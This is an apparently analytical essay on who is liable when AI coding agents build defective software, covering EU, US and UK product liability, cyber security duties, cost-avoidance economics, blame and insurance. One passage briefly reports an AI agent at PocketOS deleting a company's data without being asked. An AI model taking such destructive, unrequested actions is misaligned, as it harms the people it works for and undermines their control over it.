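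The test concerns what the public at large may expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, who it is for and how people will foreseeably use it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Henneberg (2026), in *Time to Pay Up, Vibe Coders*, applies this to a hypothetical application that miscalculates insulin doses and concludes that the notice "AI can make mistakes" would not protect its maker from liability.

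Patients are surely entitled to expect that a clinic's site will send them their own exercise plans. The clinic might reply that a plan is only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader harmed by following a newspaper's advice about putting grated horseradish on the skin, holding that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the clinic's plan was presumably right for the person it was written for, and the software sent it to someone else. As Henneberg puts it, wrong output can show that the product worked badly, even though the output is not itself the product.

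The patient has to prove that the site was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the clinic to disclose relevant evidence, which would presumably include the manager's chat with the agent. Article 10 then lets the court presume part of her case in certain situations:

- *Defectiveness*, if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose.
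- *Defectiveness*, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- *Defectiveness*, if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- *Causation*, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- *Either or both*, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

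The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Sweden and Finland left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, which would make the last presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive lets them do this.

Under these rules, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, which answers much of Wang's objection that victims could never prove what went wrong in code that no human understood. In this case the claimant may not need the last presumption, because another patient's name on the plan would be good evidence of an obvious malfunction.

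Causation might be more contested. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) warns that causation can be hard to establish when software only prompted a person to do something harmful. Here, the patient read the plan and chose to follow it. If the plan had someone else's name at the top, the clinic could also ask the court to reduce her compensation, arguing that she should have noticed.

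### The defences

Under Article 11, a business that would otherwise be liable escapes if it proves one of the following:

- It never placed the product on the market or put it into service.
- The defect probably arose later. This does not help if the cause was software under the manufacturer's control, or a missing safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied.
- The defect exists because the product complied with the law.
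- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.
- It made only a component, and the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions.
- It modified somebody else's product, and the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect.

The defence about undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a manufacturer can't rely on being unable to read code. A simple test could have revealed the clinic's error. Some countries may refuse this defence, as Finland's draft does.

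Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a calendar package on GitHub is therefore not liable when the clinic's agent installs it, but the clinic is liable for the package as part of its site. Januschewsky suspects that even a free tool on a company's website would count as commercial, and the Directive's definitions support this, since they include products that a business supplies free of charge.

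Article 15 forbids contract terms that reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and national laws that do the same, such as financial ceilings. If the clinic's site had made patients accept a limit of €100, the patient could ignore it. The tool makers' liability caps and indemnities can still determine how the businesses divide the loss among themselves.

### Is the clinic a manufacturer?

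Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer broadly, as anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or develops one for their own use. A physiotherapy clinic that has an AI agent build its site meets this definition whoever counts as the designer. If the agent was merely the clinic's tool, the clinic developed the site, and if the agent's maker did the designing, the clinic had the site designed.

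The manager would probably not be a manufacturer herself, because she built the site for the clinic as part of her job. Someone who sells an application in their own name has no employer to take that role, so Nico Wittenberg, who built a travel application alone, would be its manufacturer. A parent who makes a fixture list for a children's team would normally be outside the rules, because the activity is not commercial.

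It is less certain that the clinic supplied a product, because the Directive covers software but not services as such. Software that people use online counts as a product, but a business may use software in the background to provide a service. The European Law Institute suggests asking who is mainly using the software. Under this test, a provider supplies a product if it gives customers a tool, such as a companion chatbot for consumers, and a service if it uses the software to do something for them.

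The clinic's site does both. Patients operate the booking page themselves, but sending them exercises is part of their treatment. The Institute proposes this test only tentatively, until the Court of Justice rules.

Even if the court called it a service, the patient could argue from *Veedfald* (2001), an older case about a hospital. A Danish hospital had made a fluid for preparing donated kidneys, and another hospital run by the same authority used it. The fluid was defective and ruined a kidney. The Court of Justice applied the product liability rules even though the patient had received only medical treatment and had never bought the fluid. By analogy, a clinic that makes its own software and treats patients with it could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The Institute thinks the court would still have to decide whether software can be separated from a service when the two are closely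 interwoven.

*Veedfald* also matters for tools that a firm uses only internally. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, thinks that internal use does not make anyone a manufacturer. He is right about the tax adviser in his example, who drafts letters with ChatGPT and makes no software, but his view is doubtful for a warehouse that builds its own program to direct forklifts. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer covers people who make products for their own use, and the Directive applies when a business first uses a product that nobody has placed on the market. A court might still interpret these rules narrowly for ordinary office software, because the recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples.

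The clinic would therefore probably have to compensate the patient, and no defence seems to apply. Since the manager skipped an easy test, the patient might well have won a negligence claim too. Strict liability would matter more if the manager had tested the site thoroughly and hired an expert who also missed the error. The clinic would then have a good defence to a negligence claim but would still have to pay under the Directive.

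### Is the tool maker liable as well?

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an article on AI and the law, warns that people who use AI-generated code could face disproportionate liability for flaws they could not have detected. It suggests that the AI's developer may share that liability under the Directive, but it is unsettled how a court would reach that result. Suppose that the clinic used Lovable.

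The patient could argue that the coding agent is itself a defective product. It is software, and the Directive treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. She need not have been Lovable's customer, because any individual injured by a defective product may claim. But she would have to persuade a court that an agent is defective if it makes this kind of mistake, and nobody expects programmers or their tools to be infallible. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, says in MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that proving a normal product is defective is hard enough.

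According to Henneberg, the legal scholar Ulrich Schenk argues that people cannot expect every answer from a general-purpose chatbot to be correct, partly because its maker cannot foresee what they will do with it. This argument would help the tool makers, but it applies less well to Lovable, which sells non-programmers a way to make and publish working applications. A court has to consider how Lovable presents its product and who uses it. A line in Lovable's terms telling users to check the code would not make a defective agent safe.

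Alternatively, the patient could argue that Lovable made a defective *component*, which the Directive defines as any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The argument has to rest on the code the agent wrote, because the agent itself is not part of the finished site.

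However, the Directive treats source code by itself as information, and therefore not as a product. Henneberg cites another legal scholar, Raphael Brenner, who argues that a developer can be liable as the maker of a component for errors in source code they give to a manufacturer, who then turns it into a product. If a human freelancer can be liable, it would be odd for a company to escape liability because its AI wrote the same code.

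Lovable would reply that the clinic wrote the code and Lovable only supplied the tool, as the maker of a word processor does for people who write letters. Tool makers put this view in their contracts, but the patient never agreed to those contracts. Treude's objection that this view fits badly when an agent works unwatched also applies here. The component argument seems to be the patient's best, though no court has yet ruled on it.

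If the court accepted that argument, Lovable could use the defence for component makers who followed instructions. It would have to prove that the defect came from the clinic's instructions or from the design of the site. If the manager had told the agent to match plans to patients by surname, the defence would probably succeed. But her instruction was sound and the agent carried it out badly, so the defence should fail. A missing precaution that the manager never asked for would be harder to classify. Lovable might argue that the clinic's design left it out, and the patient would respond that the agent designed the site.

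### Does hosting make a difference?

Lovable and Replit also host the finished applications, which may count as a *related service* under the Directive. This is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. It counts as a component if the product's manufacturer agreed to its integration. A clinic's site cannot work without a server and a database, so hosting could qualify, although the recitals do not mention it. The recitals exclude internet access because no manufacturer controls it, and a hosting company might argue that hosting should be excluded too.

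But a company that hosts a site would be liable only if the hosting service were itself defective and made the site unsafe. The server that sent out the wrong exercise plan ran the code as written, so the patient would still have to base the claim on a defect in the code.

Hosting would matter more if the platform's own software had caused the error. Lovable supplies a built-in login and database, which stay in use after the agent has finished. If the login had confused two patients with the same name, the injured patient could trace the error to a component that Lovable had plainly made and was still running. The same applies to an AI model that works inside the finished product. According to MLex, if a model in a self-driving car caused the car to hit someone, the company behind the model would be liable alongside the carmaker, with a possible exception for free and open-source models.

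When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them. If the tool maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU, where one exists. A firm that builds a small software company's component into its product may agree in advance not to recover its losses from that company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts omitted this rule. Germany explained that its contract law already allowed such agreements.

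The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it in October 2025 because Parliament and the member states could not agree (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). A year later, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, courts will have to decide the tool makers' liability under rules written for all products.

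### Duties before anyone is hurt

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make their products secure. The Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including phone apps and computer programs.

The Act's definition of a manufacturer is somewhat narrower than the Directive's. It covers a person or company that develops such a product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. The Act has no general exemption for individuals or people who cannot program, so someone who builds a phone app with a coding agent and sells it in the EU is a manufacturer.

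Many AI-built applications may still fall outside the Act. Its recitals exclude websites that do not support the functions of a covered product, and it generally does not cover services that people use entirely online. Nearly all the applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications. The Act would probably not cover the clinic's site, which patients open in a browser. If the clinic also published a phone application, the Act could cover both that application and the server behind it.

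Some of the duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the timetable:

1. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem.
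2. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
3. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The larger problem for a lone builder is that the 24 hours begin only when they become aware of an attack, and someone who cannot read a server's logs may never notice one.

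The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A lone builder who sells a phone application will then have to:

- assess its security risks, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- protect it against unauthorised access;
- keep a list of the outside packages it contains, and give people a way to report flaws;
- supply free security updates, normally for at least five years, or for a shorter time if people will not use the product that long;
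- write technical documentation, sign a declaration that the product complies and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

Ron Elemans, an application developer quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy". He interprets the five-year period as restarting each time someone buys a particular version. This is only his interpretation, but someone who builds an application in an afternoon has probably not planned for even one five-year period. The Commission published guidance on the Act for manufacturers and developers in July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

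Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for most ordinary applications. A non-programmer could have an agent write the documentation and then sign a declaration about software they cannot judge. The signature would show who had vouched for the application's security, but the application would be no safer unless the builder also paid for a competent check.

If an application lacked a protection that the Act requires, and that protection was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the injured person could ask a court to presume that the application was defective. The Act does not appear to make a tool maker responsible for the security of what its customers build. The Act also covers software that people install on their own computers, such as Claude Code, as a product, but that coverage concerns the security of the tool itself.

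### The United States

American product liability law varies by state and is less clear than EU law on how to treat software. Most states follow section 402A of the second *Restatement of Torts*, which makes sellers strictly liable for defective products. The second and third *Restatements* were written with tangible products in mind, but the European Law Institute reports that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

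The main cases concern chatbots and social media. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. In the K.G.M. case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. The verdict covered defective or negligent design, so it does not clearly establish that strict liability applies to software.

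None of these cases involved a coding agent, and they would help the clinic's patient more against the tool maker than against the clinic. Section 402A applies to businesses that sell the kind of product at issue, and US courts generally regard health care as a service, so an American patient would probably have to prove that the clinic was negligent. She could try to argue that the agent was a defective product, but she would have the same difficulty as in Europe in showing what safety people may expect of it, and she would not have the help of the EU's presumptions.

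The AI LEAD Act would settle part of this question by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue the developers under federal law. A business that deploys an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It was still pending in June 2026, according to the European Law Institute.

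The bill concerns AI systems, and the clinic's site contains no AI once the agent has finished, so the bill would presumably apply to the coding agent but not to the site. The EU's position is almost the reverse, since the site is the easier product to identify and the agent's role is uncertain. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, has been working on principles of civil liability for AI since 2024, and its advisers discussed a draft on the line between products and services in June 2026.

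### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's earlier directive. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including parts of other products. A faulty program in a washing machine is covered because the machine is, but it is doubtful whether software that people download or use online counts as goods. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, began a review of the Act, partly because of digital products and AI.

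Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU Directive by the same December deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Faegre Drinker reported in June that Northern Ireland had made no significant progress. Once it implements the Directive, a patient injured by the clinic's software in Belfast will be able to claim without proving fault, while a patient with the same injury in Liverpool will probably still have to prove negligence.

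## Should the tool makers carry more of the responsibility?

Tool makers' contracts shift nearly every loss to the customer. No court has yet decided whether a tool maker must pay when its agent writes dangerous code, so legislators and judges can still settle the question.

The argument for holding tool makers more responsible is that those who can prevent harm should answer for it. A tool maker can build in protections that a non-programmer could not name, and it profits from selling to non-programmers. On this view, it should answer for the defects those protections would have prevented.

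Deng and colleagues come to a similar view after their audit. They describe a "responsibility misalignment", in which the agent does most of the design and coding but leaves security review, release and maintenance to a user who may be unable to do any of them. They want tool makers to take requirements common to most applications, such as access checks on the server, and make them rules that the software around the model enforces at every stage.

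Under this argument, tool makers would pay only for defects that a feasible protection would have prevented. That limit greatly affects what the tools would cost.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the economic version of the argument. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Calabresi held that accident law should, besides doing justice, minimize the total cost of accidents, preventing them and dealing with them. That means placing the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent it at the lowest cost.

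Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (a Spanish translation of their Yale Law Journal article), describe a $100 accident that one party could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If victims who fail to take sensible precautions get no compensation, the first party may do nothing and rely on the victim to be careful. The victim then prevents the accident, but spends $45 more than the first party would have. A contract that leaves all the checking to the builder can waste money in the same way.

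They also point out that the cost of a precaution should be spread over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to product design, noting that the maker changes the design once, while users would have to be careful every time.

In this invented example, 10,000 small businesses use one platform to build sites that hold customers' records. Each site has a 2% chance per year of a leak that does $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $1,000 per site per year. An expert review costs $1,650 per site per year and prevents 90% of leaks. The tool maker could instead add an automatic test that tries to open records without permission and blocks the release if it succeeds. The test costs $500,000 a year to maintain plus $20 per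 site, and prevents 60% of leaks.

| Invented example | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Every builder hires an expert | $16.5 million | $1 million | $17.5 million |
| The tool maker adds the test | $0.7 million | $4 million | $4.7 million |

The expert prevents more leaks, but a builder would pay $1,650 to avoid an expected loss of $900. By Learned Hand's formula, a builder who skips the review isn't careless. If the law holds only careless builders liable, the customers whose records leak will bear the losses. But if the tool maker has to pay for leaks that the test would have stopped, it has good reason to spend $700,000 to avoid paying $6 million.

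The builders could in principle pay for the test themselves, at $70 each. But competition may not push platforms to offer the test, because people who have never heard of access control can't compare platforms by how well they provide it.

The answer depends partly on how many leaks the test prevents. If it prevented only 5%, it would cost more than it saved. It also depends on the defect. The clinic manager could have found the mismatched exercise plans in ten minutes with two invented patients, whereas the tool maker would have had to learn how each clinic matches plans to people. The manager was probably the cheapest cost avoider for that defect.

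Courts rarely have figures like these. Calabresi and Hirschoff therefore suggest that a court should place the loss on whichever party was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the result, rather than weigh the costs itself. Unlike a builder, who sees one project, a tool maker can compare failures across millions.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that looking for the cheapest cost avoider goes wrong with AI. The most visible person at the point of injury, such as a doctor or a driver, often seems to be the right one to hold liable but has little control over the system's risks. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and manage those risks at scale. Despite its title, the paper builds on the older theory, taking up Calabresi and Hirschoff's question about who is best placed to decide. But Segal's examples are medical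 AI, self-driving cars and credit scoring, where the AI keeps making decisions. The clinic's site is ordinary code once the agent has finished, so the tool maker can keep monitoring the site only if it also hosts it.

### What the tool maker does not know

Tool makers can object that they sell a general tool and don't know what people will use it for or how much harm a mistake could do. According to the legal article *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, courts can usually decide who is responsible for an AI's output if the user had a lot of control over it or if the developer could foresee the use and its dangers. A non-programmer has little real control over the code, so deciding who is responsible depends largely on what the tool maker could foresee.

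However, the agent receives information about the software's purpose as it works. The one that built the clinic's site had to set up a patient database, so the tool maker's system had information showing that the site would hold medical records. Some protections also don't depend on the builder's trade. For example, a server should check who is requesting a private record, whether the site belongs to a clinic or a library.

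The tool maker has a stronger case when the software depends on facts that only the builder knows. For example, an agent can't work out which of the clinic's staff may read a patient's notes. It can ask the manager, and if she gives a wrong answer, she should be responsible for the result.

The tool maker also has a good defence when users mean to do harm. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* points out that a designer can often prevent users' mistakes easily, but someone acting in bad faith can adapt to whatever the designer does. A builder who disguises a fraudulent site to get it past the checks should answer for it.

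### The builder pressed the button

The clinic manager's choice to release the software was only partly informed, because the preview could not show her that the server was open. This weakens another objection, that the builder chose to release the software.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer can't escape liability by blaming the user for not intervening if the developer's design hid what the agents were doing. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts ask whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to check an important step before the agent took it. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The user might share the blame if they had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

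Responsibility for clicking a "Publish anyway" button could also depend on whether the builder had a real chance to check the software. A builder who publishes after an AI has shown that it can open a made-up patient's record should bear most of the responsibility, but one who has seen only a technical warning about a database policy had no such chance.

Moving all of the responsibility to the tool maker would create a different problem, because builders would have less reason to spend even ten minutes testing a site. Calabresi and Hirschoff note that people who could easily prevent an accident may not bother if somebody else will always pay for it.

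Dividing the loss keeps both parties careful. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, cite a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between the developer of an automated system and the organisation that used it, in proportion to what each did wrong. It applies when someone sues under the state's discrimination law over an important decision that the system influenced. The same approach could apply to other kinds of harm, though this law wouldn't help the clinic's patients.

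### Open models and higher prices

Some AI models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run them. Their publisher may have no contract with the user, and may be unable to see what the user builds or stop the user from removing a safety check. In such cases, making tool makers liable would leave nobody to hold accountable.

But most non-programmers use a platform, and a platform can test a site before release no matter which model wrote the code. A more convincing objection is that strict rules might drive some builders to tools with no checks. For now, that would presumably affect programmers more than clinic managers, because running a model yourself takes some technical skill.

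The most serious objection is that liability could make the tools too expensive for the people they help. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* observes that innovative technologies, such as COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts, have often had limited exposure to lawsuits. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers facing large damages awards and very high insurance premiums left the market.

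In the invented example, making the tool maker pay for every leak would cost it $470 per site per year even with the test, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in only $240 a year. If the tool maker had to pay only for leaks that the test would have stopped, it could run the test and add $70 to the price. The limited rule therefore answers most of this objection, at least if the protection is cheap.

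The limited rule has a drawback too, because a court must decide which protections were feasible and whether one of them would have prevented the harm. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger, strict liability probably brings more claims than negligence does but makes each one cheaper to resolve.

Higher prices would also discourage some software that does more harm than good. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, costs 80 to do carefully and still causes 30 of harm to others. Someone liable only for carelessness will go ahead because they gain 20, even though society as a whole loses 10. Some sites that store medical records may be like that. A fixture list for a children's team surely isn't, so charging both the same for liability would be a mistake.

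### A gap, a crumple zone and a duty to find out

Economics can identify who should have a reason to prevent the next leak, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame for the last one. Three ideas about blame are useful here:

- *Responsibility gap*: the philosopher Andreas Matthias described this in 2004. As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the operator of a system can't fully predict what it will do, so no human meets the conditions for being responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either.
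- *Moral crumple zone*: Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this term for the human nearest to a failure, who takes the blame despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this one protects the technology at the operator's expense, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its account of the work.
- *Culpable ignorance*: someone didn't know about a danger but should have found out. Not knowing is then part of the fault and doesn't excuse it.

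*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a well-known example of a crumple zone, the 2018 case in which an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed. The paper predicts that a nurse who doesn't notice that a medical chatbot has recommended a dangerous drug will be blamed in the same way.

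Experiments suggest that people do shift blame in this way, though less often than one might expect. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, one of which was a loss of business data. Thirty-six percent of the jurors put some of the blame on the AI itself in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI.

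When the AI was excluded, some of its share of the blame moved to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. That would happen even if jurors kept the proportions between the other three parties the same, and only 26 judgements moved more blame to the user or victim than that. One juror had put 40% of the blame on the company, 35% on the user, 10% on the victim and 15% on the AI. With the AI excluded, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

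*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that people held the human in a human-AI team more responsible than the AI, even when they were that human. A builder's willingness to accept blame is therefore weak evidence that they deserve it.

The crumple zone fits hidden defects in software that a non-programmer builds alone, because the contract makes that person solely responsible for code they can't read. Culpable ignorance fits their decision to publish something obviously sensitive without asking anyone. There isn't much of a responsibility gap, because the tool maker can predict that many of these applications will have flaws, even if nobody can predict which ones.

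Inside a firm, the person most likely to become a crumple zone is the employee who clicks "approve". Charpentier's article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk* (2026), gives the examples of a junior employee who doesn't understand the security risk and a senior engineer who has too many changes to review. The firm could have found out whether its approvers had the skill and time to do the job, so the culpable ignorance is often the firm's.

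Culpable ignorance best fits the professional who chooses not to read the code, because that person could have read it. But if the employer allows only two minutes per change, the professional has much less choice and may also be a crumple zone.

A responsibility gap seems most plausible when an agent does something drastic that nobody asked for. At PocketOS, for example, the founder could hardly have predicted that the agent would delete the company's data. Even in that case, the database host bore some responsibility.

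### Blocking unsafe releases

Deng and colleagues want agents to stop when they find an unresolved risk. Before release, the agent should also confirm that secret files are not public and that someone has changed any default passwords. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach for the products it covers. Lawfare notes that the United States has no general equivalent.

Professional tools already have some compulsory checks. Farrag and Saber list 15 in the coding agents and GitHub controls they studied, but nine appear to be off until someone turns them on. Claude Code's automatic mode blocks releases to live systems. This block is on by default for individual and team plans in the usual interfaces, but off when the agent runs unattended in the background, where a person is least likely to notice a mistake.

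Blocking too much would also be a problem, because builders will learn to override a tool that keeps stopping harmless sites. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, the researchers confirmed only 56% of the distinct flaws that their AI auditors suspected, but a much higher share of those that remained after another agent had tried to exploit them. A tool would therefore be wrong much less often if it showed that an attack worked before blocking a release.

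This is the best remedy for the clinic's open server, because the manager needs no expertise and the tool maker pays for it only once. It would do little for the exercise plans.

### Gatekeepers, experts and licences

App stores can refuse software before the public gets it, which makes them a natural place for a safety check. But most AI-built applications seem to run on the web, where they don't need a store's permission. The closest equivalent to an app store for these applications is the company that hosts the site or its database.

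An earlier article in Lawfare uses the idea of the cheapest cost avoider to argue that cloud and security companies such as Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare should do more to reduce harmful online content. The same reasoning applies to defective software. A hosting company could test whether a stranger can open a site's private records, even if another company's agent had written the site. Such tests would also cover software made with open-weight models. But a few large companies would have more power to keep software off the internet, and they would know less than the tool maker about what each builder intended.

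Charpentier favours stricter requirements for riskier software. An internal prototype may need little, while code that controls logins, payments, safety or regulated advice may need a documented review, with qualified staff checking the most dangerous parts. Lovable's chief executive also thinks sensitive applications need an expert, but leaves it to the builder to hire one.

With the invented numbers, an expert review pays for itself if a leak would do more than about $92,000 of damage. If the tool maker's automatic test already prevents 60% of leaks and the expert raises that to 90%, the threshold rises to $275,000. Better defaults therefore make it reasonable to demand fewer expert reviews. Since nobody can estimate such damage precisely in advance, a workable rule would have to name the kinds of data and functions that require a review, surely including medical records.

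Proposals to license people who make software have mostly concerned professional engineers. Requiring a licence from every builder would take away the main benefit of these tools and wouldn't reliably stop defects, since skilled programmers miss them too. It would make more sense to require a qualification only from the person who signs off high-risk software.

### What insurers want to know

In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products because they can insure against the risk and spread the cost among the public. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning also applies to most AI companies. Insurance can also help prevent harm, because an insurer can demand precautions before it agrees to cover a business.

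Charpentier's main concern is whether a business can show afterwards how a piece of code came into use. Suppose a coding agent changes a login check, the tests pass and someone approves the change. Months later, a customer says the change allowed an unauthorised transaction. The insurer will want to know who asked for the change, which tool made it, what tests were run and who approved it. Without those records, the insurer may be unable to establish the cause or defend the claim.

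He therefore thinks it is too vague to ask a business whether it uses AI. Better questions include:

- Which coding agents may staff use, and may they use them on customer data or payment systems?
- Does the business keep the prompts, the changes and the approvals?
- Are security scans and reviews compulsory before release?
- Does someone other than the person who prompted the agent review high-risk functions?

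He wants insurers to ask whether the human approver had the time, competence, authority and tools to challenge the result. An insurer that asked this about the clinic manager would have learned about the problem before the patients did. The article is an expert's opinion about what insurers should do, and doesn't report whether such questions reduce losses.

Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material up to May 2026. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published optional generative AI exclusions (CG 40 47 and CG 40 48) for general liability policies, which usually cover a business when a customer is injured. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion.

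It is unclear whether such exclusions apply to AI-built software. CG 40 47 refers to harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". An AI had written the code that sent the wrong exercise plan, but no AI was running on the clinic's site at the time. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the clinic could reply that it arose out of an ordinary software error.

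Other policies don't mention AI. Leung and colleagues call this "silent" exposure, after the problem of "silent cyber", where policies written without computer attacks in mind turned out to cover them. *End silent AI emerging AI exclusions coverage fragmentation and practical implications*, from the American law firm Fenwick, warns businesses renewing their policies in 2026 that a claim may now fall into a gap between two policies. A clinic with one policy for injuries and another for data breaches could find that neither covers the harm its site caused.

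AI-specific insurance is also becoming available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in April 2025 Armilla launched liability cover backed by the Lloyd's of London market. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out that insurers who only exclude AI could lose customers to those willing to cover it. But Leung and colleagues recorded what insurers say in public, and actual policy wording may be narrower.

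The hardest risk to insure is one that affects many customers at once. An insurer can pay for one clinic's leak because most clinics don't have a leak in the same year. If a popular agent starts leaving the same check out of the software it builds, thousands of its users could make claims at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company more easily than an AI provider's mistake that affected many companies. An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on the same agent, but only the tool maker can correct the agent for all of them.
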